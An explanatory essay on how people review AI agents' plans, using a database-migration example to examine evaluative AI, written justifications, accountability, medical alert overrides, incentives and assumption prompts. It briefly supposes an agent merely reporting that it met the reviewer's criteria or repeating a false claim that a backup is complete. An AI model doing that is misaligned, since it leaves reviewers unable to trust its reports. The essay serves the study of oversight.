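All these designs eventually show the user a recommendation. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed leaving it out, an approach he called evaluative AI. The system points out the most likely options and offers evidence for and against each, and the user chooses which to explore. A medical system might list diseases A and C as the most likely and let the doctor look at the evidence for and against each, instead of announcing that the patient has A.

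According to Kornowicz, Miller argues that people first narrow the options by intuition, then look for points for and against those that remain, and that a recommendation interrupts this process by giving them a conclusion to work backwards from. In Miller's view, explanations do little to help because people barely engage with them. Forcing functions make people engage more, but he thinks a good system should also help them find options, judge how likely each outcome is and weigh the consequences. He intends this approach for rare and fairly important decisions, where the extra effort is worthwhile.

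The argument is plausible, but a system that recommends nothing still influences the user, because it selects the options and the evidence. If the system overlooks the possibility that a backup has failed, its balanced lists of reasons for and against deleting the old database will not mention that risk. Leaving out the recommendation also deprives the user of useful information when the AI is better at the task than the user.

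Kornowicz tested the evidence part of the proposal. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as their age and whether they worked part-time, and estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. The AI was a simple statistical model, and its evidence was the facts that had raised or lowered its estimate. People in the evaluative AI group had to click to see the evidence on each side.

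The table gives the Brier score, for which lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| | Brier score | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence only, shown at once | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 0.230 | 52 seconds |
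| The model alone | 0.178 | – |

Evaluative AI had the worst average, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.154). Its users took significantly longer than those given no AI or a recommendation alone. Only 63% of its users opened both sides of the evidence every time.

When people described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned roughly three facts about the individuals on average, and those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that people with any form of AI may have handed some of the thinking over to it, which is the opposite of what Miller intended. But they may also have left out facts because they were describing the AI.

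This test was demanding in some ways but poor in others. Four estimates per person give a noisy score, and the model was not much better than the people, 44% of whom beat it without help. The evidence also showed only which facts had moved the model's estimate, so it could help people understand the model but gave them no independent way to tell when it was wrong.

Other results are more encouraging. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) in which a similar design improved decisions about house prices without taking longer. Participants saw some evidence by default and had only six facts to consider. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of pilots whose main difficulty was combining information from several sources. Highlighting problems at nearby airports led to less overreliance than recommending an airport, and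 pilots accepted it better.

An agent that has to carry out a plan must propose one, but it could still present a single decision within the plan this way. For the old database, it could list the options of deleting it today or keeping it for a month, along with the backup's size and the storage cost, and let the reviewer choose.

### When users cannot draft the plan themselves

Most of these experiments asked for a short answer that people could attempt on their own. But a plan may have 40 steps, and the user may have delegated the job because they don't know how to do it. Someone who has never moved a database will probably leave the row count out of their own draft, so if the agent leaves it out too, comparing the drafts will not reveal the omission. They may also object to sound steps, such as making the old database read-only, because they had not thought of them.

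Having reviewers draft their own plan first is slow, even when they know how. Reicherts and colleagues asked ten people with some investing experience to build a portfolio and explain it, and the median time was about eight minutes. At that rate, drafting 1,000 plans would take about 133 hours. Drafting first makes sense for a few expensive plans and reviewers who know the work.

A quicker method is to ask the user for only one decision from the plan. Before showing the database plan, the interface could ask "When should we delete the old database?" and offer a few answers, such as today, after a test restore or in a month. This is close to the update design of Buçinca and colleagues, because the user gives a short answer and then compares it with the agent's. The designer has to know in advance which decision matters. This is easiest for actions that the user cannot undo.

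Another is to have users write down what would count as success. People can often do this without knowing how to do the job. For the database, three criteria might be enough:

1. Every customer record is on the new server.
2. If the copy turns out to be damaged, we can restore all the data.
3. No change that a customer makes during the move is lost.

The reviewer then looks for the step that meets each criterion and for evidence that the step will work. Checking the first criterion reveals that the plan lacks a row count. Checking the second leads to step 6, but only if the reviewer asks for evidence, because the plan already states that the backup is complete. Checking the third reveals that the plan copies the tables before making the old database read-only. A step that serves none of the criteria, such as removing unused accounts, may be irrelevant.

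It is not yet known whether writing criteria first improves discrimination. The nearest evidence comes from the main study by Reicherts and colleagues, in which 21 people adjusted an investment portfolio with two kinds of AI help. One AI recommended investments. The other asked people to write down their own plan and reasons, then inserted its comments into their text. The second led to slightly better outcomes and fitted better with people's own thinking, while the first offered more new ideas for less effort. People were evenly split on which they preferred. The study was small, and it tested comments on the user's own plan, whereas a reviewer with a list of criteria has to judge the agent's plan.

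Writing criteria need not add much waiting time, since the user can do it while the agent prepares the plan. Passing the criteria to the agent would probably improve the plan, but the agent might then just report that it had met each one, like the green ticks in the Microsoft study. The interface should therefore show recorded evidence beside each criterion and let the reviewer decide whether it has been met.

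## Requiring a written reason

A written reason gives other people a record of why a reviewer approved the database plan. Suppose the interface will not delete the old database until the reviewer completes the sentence "It is safe to delete this because...". While trying to finish it, the reviewer may realise that they don't know whether anyone has tested the backup. They may also realise that a colleague could read the sentence after something goes wrong.

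Requiring a written reason could improve review in two ways. Writing may improve the reviewer's thinking, in which case it should help even if nobody reads the result. Or reviewers may take more care because they expect someone to read the reason, in which case they might take just as much care if they wrote nothing and a colleague inspected some of their decisions. The difference affects the cost, because if the benefit comes from having a reader, the company has to pay someone to read the reasons.

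Most of the evidence comes from studies that combine writing reasons with accountability (having to answer to someone), or that test accountability alone. An experiment could separate the two effects by having only half of the reviewers write reasons, and telling half of each group that a colleague will examine their decisions.

### When accountability improves judgment

The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), drawing on a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, calls accountability "no panacea" for errors of judgment. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgment at all. Accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and feel no pressure to justify something they have already said or done.

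Tetlock's explanation is that people satisfy an audience with as little effort as they can. If they know the audience's opinion, they can adopt it. If they have already taken a position, they can look for arguments in its favour. When neither is possible, they have to anticipate objections from any direction, which makes them more critical of their own reasoning. Lerner and Tetlock's review also distinguishes accountability for how a decision is made from accountability for its outcome, and the usual advice is to judge the process.

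| Condition | How a company could meet it | Likely result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer does not know the reader's views | A colleague with no stake in the database move reads some of the reasons | The reviewer writes what the reader wants to hear |
| The reviewer knows about the reader in advance | The interface mentions the reader before it shows the plan | The reviewer defends a decision they have already made |
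| The reader judges the process | The reader asks what the reviewer checked | The reviewer refuses anything that might go wrong |

Reviewers in a company usually know what their manager wants. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Similarly, if a database administrator's manager wants the move finished by Friday, a reason addressed to that manager may be little more than a promise to finish on time.

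A reviewer judged only by outcomes can avoid blame by refusing every plan they have any doubt about, because only approved plans can turn out badly. But judging only the process has a drawback too. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who answered for both their process and their results were more accurate than those who answered for their process alone. A company could judge reviewers on both by giving them test plans whose quality it already knows.

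### Accountability and automation errors

In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias on two groups of people, and analysed the results by whether participants saw themselves as accountable. In a later thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance.

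The results with professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

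Mosier and colleagues found this second pattern only when they went back over the data. It does not show that feeling accountable made the pilots careful, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The experiment does suggest that telling people they are accountable does not necessarily make them feel accountable. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so the experimenter's instructions may have added little. A text box may likewise add little for an administrator who already feels responsible for the database, or for one who sees the box as paperwork.

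The same pilots often "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there but that they would have expected. This is a problem for any review step that relies on written reasons. A reviewer could write "I checked the backup log" in good faith without having opened it, because they normally check it.

### The antibiotic trial

The strongest field evidence for written reasons comes from medicine. Antibiotics do not cure colds, flu or most cases of bronchitis, yet doctors often prescribe them for these illnesses. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, suspected that doctors already knew the guidelines and that more teaching would achieve little, so they designed a trial of three other approaches. The trial ran for 18 months in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians.

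In one approach, which the researchers called accountable justification, the electronic health record asked for a reason:

1. The doctor ordered an antibiotic and entered a diagnosis that did not call for one, such as a cold.
2. An alert appeared with a short summary of the guideline.
3. If the doctor still wanted to prescribe, they had to tick a box and write a reason in their own words. The alert offered no ready-made reasons.
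4. The alert warned that the reason would go into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If the doctor wrote nothing, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".
5. If the doctor cancelled the antibiotic, they did not have to write anything.

The alert did not appear for patients with certain other conditions that might make the guideline inapplicable. The second approach was a list of other treatments. The third was a regular email comparing each doctor's prescribing with that of the best performers. For doctors outside the top group, the subject line was "You are not a top performer." The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three approaches.

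Daniella Meeker and colleagues published the results in 2016. The table shows the share of visits for these illnesses that ended with an antibiotic.

| | At the start | After 18 months | Change relative to control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points (95% CI −9.1 to −2.9) |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points (95% CI −6.9 to −1.6) |

The list of other treatments had no statistically significant effect.

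Requiring a written reason reduced antibiotic prescribing by about seven percentage points, or one fewer prescription for every 14 visits. Prescribing fell by 18 points in the practices with the requirement, but it also fell by about 11 points in the control practices. A before-and-after study without a control group would have made the effect look more than twice as large.

The true effect may be somewhat larger than seven points, because all the clinicians, including those in the control practices, had been taught the guidelines. The paediatrician Jeffrey Gerber also points out, in an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important* (2016), that the control group knew someone was monitoring their prescriptions. They may have prescribed less as a result, which would hide part of the benefit of the other approaches.

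### After the prompt was gone

The researchers then stopped all the interventions and tracked the same medical practices for another year. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives the rates, which start at slightly different values from the trial's final figures.

| | When the interventions stopped | A year later |
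|---|---|---|
| Written reason | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| List of other treatments | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |

The gap between the written-reason group and the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, partly because prescribing kept falling in the control practices, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. The group that had received comparisons with peers still prescribed less than the control group.

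The researchers think the emails may have made careful prescribing part of doctors' professional self-image, whereas the written reasons depended on the prompt (Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine, *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, 2017). Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up, suggests that clinics keep such prompts permanently.

These results suggest that the requirement changed what doctors did more than how they thought. If 18 months of writing reasons had taught doctors to judge these cases better, more of the benefit should have lasted. The emails also led to a similar reduction without requiring anyone to write anything. But this evidence is indirect, because a prompt could improve thinking each time it appears without creating a lasting habit. The trial also cannot separate the effect of writing a reason from the effects of the rest of the alert, which reminded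 doctors of the guideline, exposed them to their colleagues' judgment and made prescribing more work than not prescribing.

For plan review, the trial's main limitation is that the prompt appeared only when a guideline had already classified the prescription as inappropriate, so almost any reduction in prescribing was an improvement. The trial measured the equivalent of the unsafe approval rate but not the legitimate approval rate, and therefore cannot show whether doctors became better at telling good prescriptions from bad ones. If the prompt had appeared on every antibiotic order, it might also have discouraged doctors from prescribing antibiotics for pneumonia. Doctors could perhaps also have avoided the prompt by entering a different diagnosis.

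An agent's designer can copy the antibiotic trial most closely where the company already has a rule it trusts, such as "never delete the only other copy of the data until someone has restored the backup". Software can then detect an apparent violation and ask for a reason. Asking for a reason at every step of every plan would be a different intervention, and the trial provides little evidence about it.

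### Who has to justify what

In the antibiotic trial, clinicians had to give a reason only when they prescribed. Persell and colleagues chose this arrangement to make following the guideline the default. They expected people to favour a default because it takes less effort and looks like a recommendation. People also tend to regret a bad result more when it follows from an active choice, and to give more weight to what they lose by leaving the default than to what they gain.

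If reviewers must write a reason for only one decision, whether approval or rejection, the other becomes the easier option. For example, an interface that accepts an approval with one click but asks what is wrong with a rejected plan makes approval easier, even if the designer only wanted useful comments for the agent.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a plan is bad. Suppose that approving a bad plan would cost the reviewer H minutes of their own time, rejecting a good one would cost R minutes, and writing a reason takes w minutes. If nobody has to write anything, the reviewer saves time by rejecting the plan when pH > (1 − p)R, which is the same as p > R/(R + H). A required reason adds w to one side:

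- **Reason for approving:** reject when p > (R − w)/(R + H)
- **Reason for rejecting:** reject when p > (R + w)/(R + H)
- **Reason for both:** reject when p > R/(R + H), as before

Suppose that H is 54 minutes and R is 6 minutes. Without a written reason, the reviewer rejects plans that seem more than 10% likely to be bad. Requiring a three-minute reason for approving lowers this threshold to 5%, while requiring one for rejecting instead raises it to 15%. If the reason for approving took six minutes, the threshold would be zero and the reviewer would save time by rejecting everything.

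The effect is large because these figures include only what the reviewer personally bears. If the reviewer felt ten times as much of the company's loss, H would be 540 minutes and R would be 60, and a three-minute reason would move the threshold by only half a percentage point. People do not calculate like this, but the example shows why a little paperwork can influence someone who bears little of the harm from a mistake.

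In this calculation, the requirement changes only the reviewer's readiness to reject. It helps the reviewer tell good plans from bad ones only if writing the reason leads them to check something that changes p, such as the size of the backup file. Requiring a reason for both decisions removes the bias towards one of them, but it takes the most time and adds to approval fatigue.

The requirement could instead depend on what the action does. The reviewer would have to write a reason for deleting the old database, whether the agent proposed deleting it or keeping it, but not for keeping it for a month. This makes caution the easier option when a mistake would be permanent, without making it harder in general to disagree with the agent. It works poorly when delay is itself dangerous, as with a plan to close a security hole that attackers are already using.

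### What doctors do when they override an alert

Hospitals have long experience with requiring a reason only when someone rejects a computer's advice. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact, the software shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the order without giving a reason but must select one to go ahead. If people always chose the easier option, doctors would accept most warnings.

Medical staff often override warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 24,849 warnings in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors overrode 60% of these warnings, although staff had already removed many of the less useful ones from the system. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that staff at two hospitals in Riyadh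 had overridden 95% of 4.4 million alerts.

Selecting a reason from a menu takes a second or two, so w is close to zero. When a 793-bed hospital began requiring doctors to do this before repeating a recent CT scan, the share of repeat orders they dropped rose from 6.1% to 7.5%. That is about one extra cancelled scan for every 70 repeat orders, and the figures do not show whether the cancelled scans were the unnecessary ones. The antibiotic prompt had a larger effect, perhaps because doctors had to use their own words and knew that colleagues could read them, but the settings differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this.

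Many overrides are also appropriate. Alsaidan and colleagues checked 307 and found that 79% were appropriate, although the share was lower for allergy warnings. Slight and colleagues checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians in the Harvard practices who overrode warnings most often, and 68% were appropriate. Pushing doctors to accept warnings would therefore have prevented some dangerous prescriptions but also blocked many sound ones.

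In the Harvard study, Slight and colleagues took the overrides they considered appropriate and checked whether the patients' records supported the stated reasons.

| Reason the doctor selected | Overrides checked | Reason held up |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | 121 | 36% |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | 35 | 60% |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | 78 | 81% |

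The reason about the past proved true much more often than the promises were kept. Promises are also common in other studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists "will monitor" among the usual reasons for overriding both allergy and interaction warnings. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a warning about high blood pressure in kidney patients, 88% of overrides came with a promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient.

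A promise can be a good reason, but the software should treat it as a condition of approval. If a reviewer approves step 6 because they "will test the backup first", the agent should wait for the result of that test before it deletes anything. Otherwise the agent could delete data before anyone has tested the backup, and the written reason would not have made the database any safer.

### Paying people to be right

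A reviewer who gains nothing from catching a bad plan may write a reason without thinking much about it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether pay and feedback make people more careful with an AI's advice. They gave 450 people seven short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. On six, people could consult an AI assistant, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a brief explanation.

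One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The control group received neither the rewards nor the feedback. The first four rows of the table cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant, and d' and c are calculated from the first two rows.

| | Control | Pay and feedback |
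|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Threshold (c) | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Right answers with no assistant available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People who received pay and feedback rejected more wrong advice and followed more correct advice. They became much better at telling the two apart, while their threshold for following advice hardly changed.

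Wharton Executive Education (2026) rightly presents this as the research's optimistic finding, but people still followed 58% of the wrong advice they received. Even with pay and feedback, they did much worse when the assistant was wrong than when they had no assistant.

Because Shaw and Nave gave participants pay and feedback together, their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Higher pay alone reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, so pay probably helped here too. Feedback may have mattered more, since someone who follows the assistant and then learns it was wrong has good reason to check its next answer. Plan reviewers rarely get such quick feedback, but a company could give it on test plans.

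Companies may also reward speed without intending to. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, a 30-second limit on each puzzle cut correct answers from 51.9% to 38.9% when the assistant was available, partly because the researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong. A reviewer with a queue of plans and a target for clearing it faces a similar limit. Filling in a compulsory text box takes time they could have spent on the backup log.

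### When pay makes people avoid explanations

Pay can also discourage people from looking at information. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans, using an AI's predictions of who would fail to repay. Some explanations showed that the AI penalised women and borrowers who were not white. People who saw this were more likely to override the AI, even though its recommendation would have made the most profit.

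People whose bonus depended on borrowers repaying still wanted the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, because people who did not know how the AI had reached its prediction could follow it, keep the money and avoid an uncomfortable choice. They avoided the explanations less when these appeared purely financial or the experiment hid borrowers' race and sex, which supports that interpretation.

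Shaw and Nave's participants had no such conflict, because they earned more whenever they found the truth. A reviewer may have one, depending on what the company rewards. An administrator who gets a bonus for finishing the database move on time has a reason not to open the backup log, since finding a failed backup would delay the move by several days. If they never open it, they can truthfully write "the plan confirms that the backup is complete".

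In a secondary experiment, Chan found that people also undervalued explanations for a more innocent reason. They failed to work out in advance how an explanation would combine with what they already knew, even when it would have improved their decisions. This is another reason to show the state of the backup beside step 6 instead of behind a link. Reviewers' bonuses also should not depend on how quickly plans go through.

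### Empty reasons and how to find them

An empty reason does not explain why the decision was sound. At the Riyadh hospitals, staff who overrode an alert had to choose from a menu that let them give no reason, which they did for 38% of overrides. For another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which does not explain why the physician approved it. About four in five overrides therefore had no real explanation.

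Staff typed their own text for fewer than one override in 200. Of those 13,461 entries, 68% were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some others appealed to authority, such as "allowed by doctor". A few were informative, such as a note that a patient was struggling with refills due on different dates.

Requiring reviewers to give a reason does not ensure that they give a useful one. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* covers 291,890 overrides at medical centres of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors had to respond before they could override a critical warning, but 53% of the responses were "no reason provided". Only 20% of the reasons for overriding critical warnings were useful to the pharmacists who checked the orders.

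A decision can be right even if the reason given for it is empty. Most of the overrides that Alsaidan and colleagues checked were appropriate, and a doctor who has already dismissed the same pointless warning 50 times has little to add. A large number of empty reasons may mean that the system requires reasons too often or for the wrong things. In the kidney study, the 98 comments that doctors typed included disagreement with the recommendation and complaints that the alert disrupted their work. Designers should treat such comments as evidence about both the alert and the doctors.

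For the deletion in step 6, empty reasons would probably take forms like these:

| What the reviewer writes | What is wrong with it | What the software or a colleague can check |
|---|---|---|
| "ok" or "asdf" | It has no content | Length, and whether it contains real words |
| "Approved, looks fine" | It repeats the decision | Whether the same reviewer has used it for other plans |
| "Last night's backup is complete" | It copies the agent's own claim | How closely it matches the text of the plan |
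| "The team lead is happy with this" | It passes responsibility to someone else | Whether the team lead has seen the backup's status |
| "Will test the backup" | It is a promise | Whether the test has taken place |

A better reason would be "I restored last night's backup to a test server at 10:40 and the row counts matched". Somebody could check this claim, and it would be false if the backup had failed. The software can compare it with the record of the test, which would catch honest mistakes like those of the pilots who remembered cues they had never seen.

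Simple checks on the text catch only careless reviewers. A reviewer can ask a language model to write a specific, fluent reason, and a model given the agent's plan may well repeat the false claim about the backup convincingly. Good writing is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer thought about the decision. It is safer to require a link to a recorded fact, such as a log entry or a test result, and to limit the written part to one sentence.

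A company can check written reasons more directly by using test plans. Suppose it includes some deletions whose backups failed and others whose backups are sound. If reviewers write "backup verified" for 90% of the deletions in both groups, the phrase gives no information about the backup, even if it looks sensible in each case. If they write it for 90% of the deletions with sound backups and 10% of those with failed ones, the written reasons at least reflect a real check. To find out whether the requirement causes reviewers to check, the company would have to compare them with reviewers who see the same evidence but do not have to write anything.

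## Asking what the plan assumes and what would happen if a step changed

A reviewer who has to write why step 6 is safe will look for evidence in its favour, such as the plan's statement that last night's backup is complete. Two other prompts direct the reviewer to look for weaknesses instead. The reviewer answers an assumption prompt by stating what a step assumes, and a what-if prompt by stating how the outcome would change if a step were altered or failed.

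Both prompts involve counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something were different. The reviewer can think of one ("if the backup had failed, we would have only one copy left"), or a machine can supply one ("I would have kept the old database if the backup file had been smaller"). Reading a counterfactual is easier than thinking of one, but an agent that treats the backup's success as certain may never raise the possibility that it failed. Reviewers may also have information the agent lacks, such as that the backup server has been short of space all month.

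Psychologists have compared the two approaches outside AI. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, people read about a research study and then learned that the study was made up. One remedy for any lingering belief had them write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion. Another gave them three such arguments to consider and asked them to think of more. The researchers list the supplied arguments among the effective remedies, so people do not always need to come up with every argument themselves.

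### Considering the opposite

Assumption and what-if prompts come from an instruction to "consider the opposite". In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases share a cause: people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with what they currently believe. They ran two experiments, one on how people interpret new evidence on social issues and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They led some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

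That comparison may explain why general reminders to be careful, such as Skitka's "Verify", achieve so little. People who already think they are being fair see nothing to change when told to be fair, but telling them to consider the opposite gives them something specific to think about.

The technique can also weaken anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested figure had less influence on experts in a real-world setting after they had listed arguments against it. They attribute this to memory: an anchor makes people think of knowledge that fits it, and listing counterarguments brings conflicting knowledge to mind. Similarly, a tidy plan for moving a database might remind a reviewer of moves that went well, and a prompt to argue against the plan might help them remember one that went badly.

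More recent results are weaker. *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a study of police investigations with 293 participants, encouraged people to focus on the evidence rather than on a suspect, to try to disprove their own belief, or to do both. None of these strategies made their ratings of an innocent suspect's guilt more accurate. Most participants passed attention checks, so the researchers suspect that the instructions were too brief, or so demanding that people fell back on intuition.

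*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment with mixed results. Among people who had started from a high anchor, those who considered the opposite put the chance of using the same supplier again at 68%, while the others put it at 74%. Some of their ratings of the supplier fell by about a third of a standard deviation, and the rest hardly changed. Even the larger differences would not be significant on the usual two-sided test.

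Another problem for plan review is that considering the opposite may change reviewers' judgments without teaching them anything about the plan. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways the technique might work. People may split the difference between their first view and the alternative, or they may feel less certain and move towards the middle.

Suppose a reviewer estimates that a good plan has a 5% chance of failing and a bad plan 20%, and rejects any plan with an estimate above 25%. The reviewer approves both. If considering the opposite moves every estimate halfway to 50%, the estimates become 27.5% and 35%, and the reviewer rejects both. The reviewer has become more suspicious but no better at telling the two plans apart.

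### Asking for too many reasons

Ten objections can be less useful than two. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found this in *When Debiasing Backfires*, a study of hindsight bias, which is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. Students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who had won, and some of those then listed ways the other side could have won. The table shows the results of the second experiment, with 79 students.

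| What students did | Average probability they gave to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not learn the outcome | 48% |
| Learned the outcome | 58% |
| Learned the outcome and listed two ways it could have differed | 54% |
| Learned the outcome and tried to list ten | 68% |

Students who had to find ten alternatives found more of them, about nine on average, yet ended up surer that the war's outcome was inevitable. Sanna and colleagues argue that the students took the difficulty of the task as evidence that there were few ways the Gurkhas could have won. The harder students found the task, the more likely they judged the actual outcome to have been.

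A reviewer asked to list ten ways step 6 could go wrong might think of three, struggle for a fourth and conclude that the step must be fairly safe. Asking for one or two is better, but the experiment gives little reason to expect much from a short list either, since students who listed two alternatives did not differ significantly from those who listed none. The students were also judging a past event, so the size of the effect may not carry over to plans.

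A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, suggests a partial remedy. People listed four or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. As before, trying to list 12 made hindsight bias worse, but not when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. In plan review, that explanation would often be correct. Someone who can't name an assumption behind step 6 may know little about backups. An interface could therefore offer the answer "I don't know enough to say" and send the step to a colleague, instead of treating an empty box as a sign that nothing is wrong.

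### Testing both prompts on AI plans

Ghosh and colleagues tested assumption and what-if prompts on plans written by AI. They recruited 214 people in the UK and the US through an online platform and gave each person five writing tasks. The researchers had prepared the plans with the language model GPT-4o and planted errors in three of them.

| Task | Error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Write a notice about changes at a library | None |
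| Report on user reviews of a productivity app | An incorrect step: emphasise the positives, although many reviews were negative |
| Write an essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summarise a council meeting for the mayor | A missing step: list the follow-up actions |
| Summarise new findings about Anne Frank's death for museum executives | Irrelevant steps: sort the article into themes and stress the symbolic importance of her diary |

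Every task followed the same sequence:

1. The participant read the task and its source material, then clicked a button for help from the AI.
2. The plan appeared, followed by a finished draft that contained the same error as the plan.
3. The participant rated how well they understood the plan and how close the plan and draft were to being ready to use.
4. The participant answered the assumption prompt, the what-if prompt or both. People in the control group just clicked "Proceed".
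5. The participant rated readiness again and wrote feedback on the plan and draft. High-quality feedback could earn a bonus.

The assumption prompt covered one step at a time. Participants chose which steps to examine and had to answer for at least one. On average they looked at several. The faulty step in the app task was to emphasise commonly cited positives, and the question was what assumptions lay behind it. GPT-4o had written two possible answers. One was that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence and matters most. The other was that a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive. Participants could tick either or both, or write their own answer.

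The what-if prompt covered the whole plan and had the same wording for every task. Participants first answered "Which is the most critical step in the plan?" by picking a step from a list. They then described in a few words what would happen if that step failed or changed, or answered "No impact". Neither prompt had a right answer, and participants received no feedback on their choices.

### What the prompts changed

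The researchers read each person's feedback to see whether it identified the planted error. They measured overreliance on the three faulty plans and underreliance on the two sound ones. Cramér's V in the table measures the strength of a difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Order of the groups | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Lowest with the assumption prompt, highest with the what-if prompt | Assumption against what-if (V = 0.19) |
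| Underreliance | Lowest with the assumption prompt, highest with no prompt | None |
| Accurate feedback | Highest with the assumption prompt, lowest with the what-if prompt | Assumption against what-if (V = 0.12) |
| Changed the readiness rating | Most often with the assumption prompt, least often with no prompt | Assumption against no prompt and against what-if (V = 0.12 for each) |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but it was not significantly better than no prompt. It led to less overreliance than the what-if prompt, by at most 19 percentage points given the size of the groups. Overreliance was highest in the what-if group, so part of this difference may be because the what-if prompt increased overreliance.

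Encouragingly, the assumption group had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance, as would be expected if its members were better at telling sound drafts from flawed ones. However, the difference in underreliance could be due to chance, and one of the two sound drafts was a 45-word library notice that gave people little to object to.

People who answered both the assumption prompt and the what-if prompt did not do significantly better than any other group. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a second prompt spreads people's attention over more questions without helping them find the fault.

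The prompts did not significantly increase the workload people reported for the tasks as a whole. People found the assumption prompt less mentally demanding than the two prompts together. They rated their effort for five tasks in an hour, so the ratings do not show how a reviewer would feel about answering the same question every day.

### Problems with the statistics

The main comparison of overreliance is less certain than it looks. The reported statistics imply that the test counted three answers from one person as if they came from three people. Someone who reads carelessly will tend to miss several errors, so three answers from one person provide less independent evidence than answers from three people would.

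A second analysis took this into account, along with differences in personality and experience with AI, and its results suggest the opposite. Estimated accuracy was 33% with the assumption prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt. The odds of accurate feedback in the assumption group were 0.45 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75).

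The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded the answers backwards in this analysis, so that 1 stood for a mistake. It would also explain why accuracy in the same model is higher on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, when the simple averages show the reverse. If the coding is backwards, the four accuracies become 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, in the same order as the simple averages. The odds ratio becomes about 2.2 in favour of the assumption prompt (1.3 to 3.7), so the prompt would be significantly better than no prompt.

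The difference between the assumption group and the control group is also unreliable, because the analysis gives p = 0.002 for it in one place and p = 0.33 in another. Correcting for multiple comparisons could not explain a gap that large. For now, the experiment offers moderate evidence that this assumption prompt works better than this what-if prompt, and only weak evidence that it works better than no prompt.

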